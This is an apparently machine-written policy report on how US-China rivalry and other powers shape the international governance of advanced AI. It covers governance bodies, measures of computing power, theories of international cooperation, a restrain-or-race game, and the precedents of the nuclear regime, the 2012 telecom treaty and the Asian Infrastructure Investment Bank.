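# US-China rivalry, the rise of other powers and the international governance of AI to 2030

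## Which bodies and which states could govern advanced AI?

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules, promises and organizations through which states try to manage a technology that crosses their borders. The hardest part is governing advanced AI, or frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. American companies make most of the leading models, Chinese companies make most of the others, and people in nearly every country use them. As of December 2026, no world body has authority over the development or use of these models. About ten bodies each handle some part of their governance, and the United States and China both take part in roughly half of those bodies.

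In 2023 a single world agency for governing AI briefly looked possible. Three co-founders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea. Less than a year later the search for one institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI raised too many different problems, and the powers that would have to agree were too strongly at odds. States have since built a messier set of arrangements.

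### The terms

An international institution is a lasting set of rules that states have agreed on, with or without an organization to run it. The code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies issued in 2023 counts as one, although the G7 has no permanent staff. Scholars often call the rules for a single area of policy a regime. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) uses the usual definition, from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the expectations of those involved converge. Because this definition depends on expectations, a treaty that nobody expects the others to keep is barely a regime.

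A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with none ranked above the others. Climate policy works this way, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks and networks of cities. The Carnegie Endowment expected the same for AI and saw advantages in it, since states can choose members to suit the task and start before they have a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping (taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the answer one wants).

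Fragmentation is the division of governance among separate institutions, which may support, tolerate or contradict one another. Biermann and colleagues use the word neutrally and treat it as a matter of degree. They would call governance wholly unfragmented only if every relevant country came under the same rules, took part in the same decisions and accepted the same core commitments. Almost nothing meets that standard. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which 193 states had ratified when they wrote, had not been ratified by the United States. AI governance will therefore always count as fragmented, and the useful question is how far and in what way. *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance* (Zelli and van Asselt, 2013) includes private norms in the definition as well as treaties and public organizations. That fits AI, where companies write many of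 the working rules.

Consolidation is the opposite process, in which rules, members or tasks move into fewer or better-linked institutions. Two bodies can consolidate without merging, for example by starting to accept each other's safety tests.

Polarity describes how many states have enough power to shape outcomes. A bipolar world has two such states, and a multipolar world has more than two. A pivotal power is a state or union whose choice of side or rules changes which institutions succeed, even though it does not lead in AI. The European Union (EU) and India are the obvious candidates, because companies must follow EU rules to sell there and India has the world's largest population.

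### Synergistic, cooperative and conflictive fragmentation

Biermann and colleagues sort cases by how closely the institutions are linked, whether their core norms conflict, and which states back which institution.

In synergistic fragmentation, one core institution includes almost every country and the others fit closely around it. The model case is the ozone regime, whose core is the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Four later amendments each have a smaller group of parties within the same regime. AI has no equivalent. The nearest is a pair of UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025, according to the panel's UN website, and provided for the Dialogue in the same resolution. The two fit together well because the panel's experts assess the evidence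 and governments meet in the Dialogue to discuss it. But neither body places obligations on states, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires them to phase out specific chemicals.

Cooperative fragmentation is looser. Some important countries stay outside the main institutions, or the links between institutions are weak, but the norms do not conflict and countries outside the institutions still cooperate with those inside. The example given in 2009 was the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States never ratified, although it remained in the wider climate convention. An example in AI is the set of principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, and China is not one of them. A few weeks later the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes China, adopted principles drawn from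 the OECD's text. China therefore accepted much of the OECD's language without being a member.

In conflictive fragmentation, institutions have little connection to one another, their norms conflict, and major states support different institutions. Biermann and colleagues give the example of plant genetic resources, where one treaty reaffirms states' rights over their biological resources and a trade agreement strengthens intellectual property. In AI, the best candidate is the pair of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and Pax Silica. States founded WAICO by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026, at China's initiative. Pax Silica is an American initiative of late 2025 to secure the supply chains on which AI depends. The day after WAICO's founding, President Xi Jinping warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI, The Business Times reports in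 *Waico*. Pax Silica rests on that kind of security argument. The EU has joined Pax Silica and no EU state belongs to WAICO, according to *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* by the Azerbaijani outlet Зеркало.az, which relays a Brussels outlet.

The label only partly fits, though. WAICO deals in training and joint projects and Pax Silica in chips and supply chains, so few of their rules conflict directly. Beijing has also invited the EU to join WAICO, and its ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States in November 2026, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports. The conflict so far is in who joins and how each side talks about security. Biermann and colleagues expected blurred cases like this one, and issues that move from one kind of fragmentation to another over time.

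### What would an AI regime have to do?

The Carnegie Endowment divides the work of governing AI into scientific understanding, common standards, shared benefits and collective security. Collective security includes both checking compliance and responding to incidents, which need quite different mechanisms, so it makes sense to count five tasks.

- **Assessing the science.** Governments need a common view of what models can do and how dangerous they are. This is the easiest task to agree on, because an assessment binds nobody. Its weak point is that private companies hold most of the evidence.
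- **Setting standards.** This covers the tests a developer should run before release, the results that should stop a release, and the uses that states should forbid. Common standards also spare companies a different rulebook in every market.
- **Checking compliance**, or verification: the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. For advanced AI this probably means some access to data centers or to the models themselves, which are the things rivals most want to hide.
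- **Responding to incidents.** The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* passes on a case from the researcher Christopher LaRoche. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step orders, get into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. It is unclear how either government would then convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.
- **Sharing access.** Most states have little computing power and no leading models. In the Global South, the Carnegie Endowment notes, policy discussion has dwelt more on what AI could do for development than on its dangers.

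A government can strongly want one kind of international cooperation on AI and refuse another outright, which is one reason the number of governance bodies is growing. China's new organization concentrates on sharing access to AI, and the channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on covers only incidents.

### The main bodies in December 2026

WAICO is the newest of the treaty-based bodies. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian report on the treaty text, confirms that the number of signatories later rose to 38. The newest arrangement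 of any kind is the US-China dialogue, which the two governments announced in September 2026.

| Body | Members | Tasks | Legal force | US, China, EU and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Assesses the science | None; it reports | The experts do not represent states. The US objected to the panel |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states | Discussion of policy | None | Open to all four, the EU as an observer at the UN |
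| WAICO | 38 signatory states | Shares experience and technology, aligns national strategies, runs joint research and training | Treaty; binds states that ratify it | China only. The US and EU are outside; Xinhua and Stan do not name India among the founders |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich states | AI principles, policy data, reporting by companies | Recommendation, not binding | US a member, EU takes part. China and India are not members, but India belongs to a partnership on AI that the OECD hosts |
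| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary | US and EU. India comes only as a guest, China stays outside |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | General AI principles, talks between leaders | Not binding | All four |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI convention is open to others | Standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty; binds states that ratify it | US and EU signed in 2024. China and India did not |
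| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, 28 at the first in 2023 | Declarations, scientific reports, company pledges | None | All four came to the first summit |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Ten founding members in 2024 | Shared methods for testing models | None | US and EU among the founders, China and India not |
| US–China dialogue | Two states | Exchange of views, planned channel for incidents | Political agreement, no treaty | US and China |

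All four powers have a place in the UN bodies, the G20 and the summits, but none of these can oblige a government or a company to do anything. The two treaties can bind states, but neither has the signatures of both leading powers. China backs one, and the United States and the EU have signed the other. A treaty binds a state only once the state has approved it through its own constitutional process; signing only states an intention. The founders of the Chinese-led body have only begun to give that approval. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) report that China was the first founder to ratify, in November 2026. Russia's government approved the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, which does not mean that the treaty itself entered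 into force then.

No body on the list inspects anything. The OECD collects reports that companies volunteer, and the parties to the Council of Europe's convention report to one another. This reporting is useful but falls far short of inspecting data centers. Incident response is barely covered either. The September US and Chinese texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, promise a "bilateral communication channel" and little else. The American text calls the subject super intelligence, or SI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the channel worked, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November President Donald Trump announced that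 he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

### Who holds power over AI?

Rules for advanced AI need the consent of those who can build it, or at least some leverage over them. Many of the counts come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, and from the annual AI Index by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A dash marks a gap in the comparison.

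| Measure | United States | China | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new AI computing power, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% (78% in the first half of 2026) | About 10% | – | – |
| Share of frontier computing, estimate of February 2026 | 75% | 15% | Under 5% | Part of the 5% left for all other countries |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 or 31 | 1 (France) | None listed |
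| Chip supply | Nvidia and other leading designers | Huawei, with under 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output | ASML, sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines | No leading-edge production |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | – |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud and internet companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | No company of that size | No company of that size |
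| Possible users (population) | About 340 million | 1.4 billion | 450 million | Over 1.4 billion |

**Computing capacity.** For the first row, Epoch AI used customs records to work out where AI chips ended up, then added the chips that China makes itself. The 78% figure comes via Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, which also gives China 18% of the chips by number. Those chips provide only a tenth of the computing power because Chinese buyers have weaker ones. The second row, from MUFG's bank bulletin *The AI Weekly* (2026), seems to rest on an older method that counts large clusters of chips. That method had already given China 15% in Epoch AI's figures for May 2025. Because the two rows seem to use different methods, the gap between them is not evidence of a Chinese decline. The cluster data cover only Chinese systems that analysts have verified, and the Federal Reserve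 (2026) treats them as a lower bound.

Both methods miss computing power that China uses without officially having it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent machines abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented machines provide 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China in 2026, and expects them to provide 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

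These corrections are large but do not close the gap. Even if China had a fifth of the world's AI computing power rather than a tenth, the United States would have more than three times as much. In computing power, the world is closer to unipolar than bipolar. Most of the American share is privately owned, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government does not own this hardware, though it can regulate the companies and license their exports.

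**Leading models.** The count of notable models comes from Stanford's index. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts China's total at 30, and Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* puts it at 31. This count treats a modest model and a world-leading one alike, so the performance gap between the two countries' best models matters more. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says this gap "has effectively closed". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

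The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464 (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). The percentage is the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating, and it means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. On the scale that rankings of this type normally use, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. This is a real but small lead in how much people like a chat model's answers.

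A model's ability to break into networks matters more for governance, and there the American lead looks wider. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models generally lag by about six and a half months. It calculates that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training computing should be worth about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover half of that through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing rejects accusations that its companies do this maliciously. The think tank also campaigns for tighter controls on China's access to chips, which is a reason to treat its explanation of the lag with some care.

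A lag of about six months is still the better figure for this purpose, and it makes the models row bipolar. If the lag holds, a dangerous ability that appears first in an American laboratory will reach a Chinese one within about half a year, so an agreement that left out either country would cover the problem only briefly. France has only one model on the list and India has none, which puts both pivotal powers far behind, though a count of one year's releases would miss a country that is good at adapting models made by others.

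**Chip supply.** Chip output is as uneven as the table suggests. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. But the output figures don't show how much chipmakers depend on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to do so. These supplies are chokepoints, meaning that many need them and the few who control them can cut them off to gain leverage. Chip supply is therefore the only measure of hard power on which the world is multipolar, and some of those who control it, most importantly Taiwan, have no column in the table. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as the United States.

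**Investment.** Private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the US as in China in 2025. That ratio overstates the American lead because it omits China's guidance funds, which put public money into favored industries. Spending by the big companies is probably a fairer comparison, and a Goldman Sachs forecast cited by Heffernan puts that ratio at about 7.5 to 1 in 2026. This again suggests a world closer to having one leading power than two, with China a distant second. Neither figure measures what the money buys, and Chinese developers have come within months of the leaders while spending far less.

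**Users.** Companies count weekly or monthly active users, often by their own definitions, so population is a safer guide, although it sets only an upper limit and doesn't show who pays. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic. Yet Chinese models often rank first by volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, because they are cheap and their makers publish the weights, the files that anyone can download to run the model. Downloaded copies don't appear in anyone's user count. The world is clearly multipolar in potential users, since India and the EU together have more people than the United States and China combined.

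## How does rivalry break institutions or build them?

Political scientists have argued for about forty years over how the distribution of power among states affects international institutions. Rivalry can stop two states from signing a deal that would benefit both. It can also push them to found organizations, sometimes jointly to constrain other states and sometimes separately to compete for members. Much depends on whether each side can detect cheating by the other and how much it minds the other's gains.

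### Cooperation without a dominant state

In the 1970s and early 1980s, many scholars believed that open trade and stable money needed a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the rules and bear most of the cost. This implied that the rules would weaken as American dominance faded. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, agreed that American power had helped to create the postwar regimes but argued that they could survive its decline.

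His argument rests on a distinction between harmony and cooperation. Harmony exists when each government's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. Governments cooperate when they adjust policies that would otherwise conflict. Quarrels between Washington and Beijing over AI are therefore no proof that the two cannot cooperate, because cooperation is needed only where policies conflict.

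Keohane uses economics to explain why governments so often miss deals that would help both sides. Buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a low price for all of them, and the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Governments have the same trouble telling good promises from bad ones. Keohane also borrows an example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even with no law against soot, the laundry could pay the factory $15,000 to stop, and both would be better off. But this works only with clear legal rights, full information and free bargaining, and world politics has none of them.

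International institutions supply partial substitutes by giving governments a place to meet, information about one another, and reason to expect that a breach now will affect later dealings. The GATT, the postwar trade agreement, turned trade relations from a one-off game into a repeated one. Under it, a discriminatory tariff became a violation that justified retaliation and soured other negotiations, rather than a single unfriendly act.

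Keohane also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, which is a problem for AI because it has hardly any binding regime to maintain. He adds that with more than two parties there may be no stable agreement, because some members can always do better by leaving for a different coalition. (Game theorists call this an empty core.) His cases limit how far his argument applies, because they are mostly about trade, money and oil among the United States and its allies, who had little reason to fear that a partner would turn its gains into weapons against them.

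### Who gains more?

The realist reply starts from that fear. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that Keohane and like-minded scholars had misread how the absence of a world government affects states. A state that must look after its own safety asks both whether it gains and whether it gains more than its rival. The Open University's *Relative gains*, a teaching text on China and the United States, quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz's argument that even large gains for both sides will not bring cooperation while each fears how the other will use its new strength. Advanced AI is close to the worst case for this worry, since a model that writes good software can often find security flaws in someone else's.

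Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation between two states but showed that this effect weakens quickly as the number of states grows. A calculation simpler than his own model illustrates why. Suppose a deal brings state A 2 points and its partner 3. If only these two states exist, A falls behind by 1 point, and a state that cares about relative gains would refuse. If there are also eight states that gain nothing, and A compares itself with the average of the other nine, that average is 3 divided by 9, or one third of a point, so A moves ahead by about 1.7 points. When there are many states, one that refuses such deals falls behind those that make them.

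Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Whether the result applies to AI depends on whom a state compares itself with. If Washington measures itself against the world, Snidal's arithmetic applies, but if it measures itself only against Beijing, A is still 1 point behind, however many other states there are. American and Chinese policy on advanced models looks much more like the second case, while most other governments have no single rival in AI.

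### Rival institutions and chokepoints

A state that dislikes an institution can leave it or challenge it through another institution. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes two forms of the second tactic. A coalition can move an issue to an existing body with more favorable rules (regime shifting) or create a new body (competitive regime creation).

They also trace how a dispute gets that far. A coalition first fails to change an institution from within. If the coalition has no outside option, the institution carries on as before. If it has one, the institution should normally give way, because a rival body would weaken its authority. The institution may still refuse, either because its members doubt the threat or because a veto player, such as a powerful member, blocks the change. The coalition has reason to take the outside option only after such a refusal. Strong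 states use the tactic as well as weak ones, since partners bring resources and legitimacy that a state acting alone would lack. Some challenges strengthen the older body. WAICO fits the definition only loosely, because a challenge requires an established institution with rules, and AI has had very few such institutions.

States can also use shared networks as weapons. Money, data and goods travel through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. According to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs domestic laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running it. When they agree, the United States and its allies can both monitor the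 messages that banks send one another and cut others off from the messaging network. On the internet, the United States can watch without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

Farrell and Newman think the imbalance lasts, whereas earlier liberal writers, including Keohane, expected it to shrink as new hubs appeared. Their opening example is the 2018 American decision to reimpose sanctions on Iran, which hit foreign companies with no presence in the United States and angered America's European allies. "Focal points of cooperation have become sites of control," they write. A government that has watched this happen has good reason to build its own system and to hesitate before joining the next shared one. American limits on chip sales to China now give Beijing good reason to do the same in AI.

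None of these works is about AI, so the predictions below extend their arguments to it.

| Mechanism | In a bipolar AI world | In a multipolar AI world |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions make agreement cheaper (Keohane) | A narrow US-China deal can last if the two meet often and can observe each other. Founding it is the hard part | Common rules save more effort, but stable coalitions are harder to form |
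| States fear a rival's larger gain (Grieco, Snidal) | Each leader turns down deals that help the other more | The fear weakens, unless states keep watching one particular rival |
| Rival institutions serve as a tactic (Morse and Keohane) | Both leaders can afford their own bodies and recruit for them | More states have outside options, so bodies multiply |
| Chokepoints allow coercion (Farrell and Newman) | The holder coerces, and the target builds substitutes | Several holders must agree, so coercion takes a coalition |

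Development of the most advanced AI models is currently bipolar, led by the United States and China, so limits on what developers may train or release should be the hardest thing to agree on. Chip supply is multipolar because it depends on several countries, and the theories suggest that coalitions will form around it.

The kind of coalition that forms may depend on the size of its leading state. In the formal model in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), a large leading state builds institutions with a narrow group of heavy contributors, while a smaller one gathers a broader group that contributes little. Pax Silica and WAICO closely resemble these two types, but the resemblance is suggestive at most, because the model compares leaders of different sizes and does not describe two leaders competing for members.

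### Restrain or race: a worked example

A small game shows how several of these mechanisms interact. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their development of advanced AI or to race. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's result first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

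Suppose the US and China have promised restraint and each can catch the other cheating with probability *d*. Cheating is worth 5 if it goes undetected but only 2 if it is caught, because the other state then starts racing too. On average, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*. Keeping the promise is worth 4, so restraint holds once *d* exceeds 1/3.

The one-in-three threshold depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 10, because the winner expected a lead that nobody could ever close, *d* would have to exceed 3/4. Concern for relative gains has a similar effect. If each state subtracts half of its rival's result from its own, mutual restraint is worth 2 and mutual racing 1, while racing alone is still worth the original 5 because the rival gets nothing. The required *d* again rises to 3/4. If each state subtracts the whole of its rival's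 result, restraint never beats cheating, however good the inspectors are. Grieco's argument therefore implies that verification becomes more important as concern for relative gains grows, until at the extreme it is useless.

Repetition can partly replace inspection. If the states choose each year whether to race, discover any cheating by the next year and then race forever, restraint holds as long as each values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. This is a simple version of Keohane's repeated game. Restraint breaks down if either side believes that a single year's lead could settle the contest for good, as some people in AI do.

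**Trust.** If the value of racing alone falls from 5 to 3, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to racing, so each state has to guess what the other will do. The value could fall because racing alone is dangerous for the racer, or because detection has improved, since at *d* = 2/3 cheating is worth exactly 3. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. Two governments that both want the deal can still end up racing because neither is sure enough of the other. Regular meetings and shared information help here even though they enforce nothing.

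If a third state stays outside the deal and keeps racing, it catches up while the other two hold back, so mutual restraint is worth less than 4 to them. If it is worth 3.5, each needs to expect the other to hold back with a probability above 4/5. Below 3, the deal collapses because racing is again the better choice whatever the other does. At 2.5, for example, a state gets 3 instead of 2.5 by racing when the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 when the other races. No amount of trust between the two will then save the deal. They have to bring the outsider in, slow it down, or make racing alone less attractive.

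No state other than the United States and China is close enough in advanced AI to do this today. But a company or state that built on published model weights might do it more cheaply, so the two leaders have some reason to care about everyone else's rules.

The game treats each country as one player, though private companies build the models and governments only partly control them. It gives both sides equal payoffs, though a freeze would preserve an American lead in computing power. It omits false alarms, which could wreck a deal that both sides are keeping. It also keeps the payoffs fixed, whereas *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a feedback loop in which arming to deter a rival makes peace less valuable and so encourages more arming.

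The game's most serious omission is probably bargaining. It offers only one form of restraint, which each side can accept or reject, while real governments must first settle who gives up what. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, because a cheat has more to lose. But it also makes a deal harder to reach, because both sides will live with the terms for years, so each holds out for better ones. He thinks this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than older theories of cooperation do.

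### Nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1968

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work and inspect the rest, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and setting up the controls afterwards. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed without Soviet support, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

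Each government wanted the other to go first, because going first risked the payoff of 0 in the game's table. Relative gains also mattered, because the plan would have halted Soviet weapons work while American scientists kept what they already knew. The terms would also have lasted indefinitely, and Fearon expects bargaining to be hardest over such terms.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was far less ambitious. It helps its members use nuclear technology in power stations, medicine and farming, and it checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state under its safeguards declares the material it has. Inspectors then measure it, compare the results with the operator's records, put seals on containers and leave cameras running. If the agency's board finds a state in breach, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, because the agency has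 no force of its own.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards mainly because the agency had no power to inspect their own weapons. Moscow had little enthusiasm for the early safeguards but came to support them in the 1960s, when it had grown more worried about who would get the bomb next, especially West Germany. Washington also worried about the bomb spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned that shared interest into law. It let the five states that had already tested a weapon keep their arsenals, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other party had to give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and gained a right to civil nuclear technology.

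The United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, built a strong institution together to restrain third states. Their own stockpiles remained enormous, and the Soviet one kept growing into the 1980s. In the terms of the game, they restrained the outsider long before they restrained each other. The case also fits Keohane's claim that regimes are easier to keep than to create. The treaty's drafters gave the job of inspection to an agency that already existed, and that agency survived every crisis of the Cold War.

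An AI bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have Washington and Beijing agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from everyone else. But a bomb needs scarce material that an inspector can weigh, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make one. Anyone can copy a model's weights, and the original stays intact, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Chips are a better parallel to plutonium, but they are also in wide commercial use. The treaty also assumed that countries with the weapon would not share it, whereas several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The United States and China also could not offer other countries civil AI while withholding the dangerous kind, because the same model can often be used for both.

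### The telecommunications treaty of 2012

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that oversees the rules for connecting national telephone and radio systems. In December 2012 its members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more say over the internet. At the time ICANN, an American nonprofit, coordinated the internet's names and addresses under a contract with the US government, so an important hub was under American authority. Taking the matter to the ITU was regime shifting in Morse and Keohane's sense.

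The sponsors withdrew their boldest proposal during the conference. The final text still included articles on network security and bulk email, and came with a non-binding resolution on the internet. Eighty-nine states signed, while fifty-five, including the United States, the members of the EU and India, did not. Two versions of the treaty have coexisted ever since, because the 1988 text still applies to the states that rejected the new one.

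The practical damage was small. Calls and data kept crossing borders, because network operators want to connect with one another whatever their governments have signed. Fearon recounts that theorists in the 1980s used the choice of telecommunications standards as an example of easy cooperation, since everyone loses from a mismatch and the main dispute is over which standard to pick. Neither camp abandoned the agency. The Carnegie Endowment describes the agency's leadership elections as increasingly contentious, and in 2022 the American candidate beat the Russian one by 139 votes to 25.

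The comparison with AI is weakest here. American and Chinese models can work without connecting to each other, so no commercial interest would hold the system together if governments split over a treaty. The ITU's members could also fall back on an older set of rules, which AI doesn't have. The case is more useful as a guide to how pivotal powers behave. Being a democracy did not determine which side a country took. The EU and India helped to prevent general acceptance of the new treaty without building anything themselves, while Brazil, South Africa and South Korea signed it.

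### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

In October 2013 Xi Jinping proposed a new bank to lend for roads, ports and power plants in Asia. China's share of votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank was far smaller than its share of the world economy. IMF members had agreed in 2010 on a reform that would give China more votes, but the US Congress held it up for five years. These events closely follow the sequence Morse and Keohane describe, in which a state with a veto blocks reform and a dissatisfied state turns to an alternative. China's huge foreign reserves made its alternative credible.

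Washington urged its allies not to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italry followed within days. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including India, its second-largest shareholder. The United States and Japan stayed out. Snidal's argument explains this split fairly well. The United States minded Beijing's gain in standing because it was competing with China for leadership, while the Europeans were not and could consider contracts and votes on the board.

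The new bank, a product of rivalry, gave borrowers another source of money and did little harm to the older banks. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, but the bank adopted standards similar to those of existing lenders and financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. This is closer to what Biermann and colleagues call cooperative fragmentation than to conflict.

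China is in a weaker position with WAICO than it was with the bank. It had plenty of money to found the bank, but in AI the scarce resource is computing power, and China is short of it at home. It can give away model weights and training courses cheaply, which may be enough for poorer countries but gives richer ones less reason to join. The bank also had a long-established institutional model to copy and partners willing to share projects from the start. European governments risked little more than a complaint from Washington when they joined the bank, but those that depend on American chips and cloud services have more to lose by joining WAICO. The largest EU states all joined the bank, but none has joined WAICO.

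## What does the United States want instead of global rules?

The United States wants other countries to run their AI on American technology, and it wants no international body to regulate that technology. Washington decides who may buy the best chips, helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, and recruits partners to secure the supply chain. These policies give it a good deal of influence over other governments and commit it to very little.

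### The case against a world regulator

Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He conceded that the technology has some bad elements that need careful management.

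The policy goes back at least to the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. In it, officials complain that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies have too often promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance. Under the plan, American diplomats are to stay in these bodies and argue for an approach that favors innovation and counters authoritarian influence. *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (Scott, 2025) quotes the larger aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

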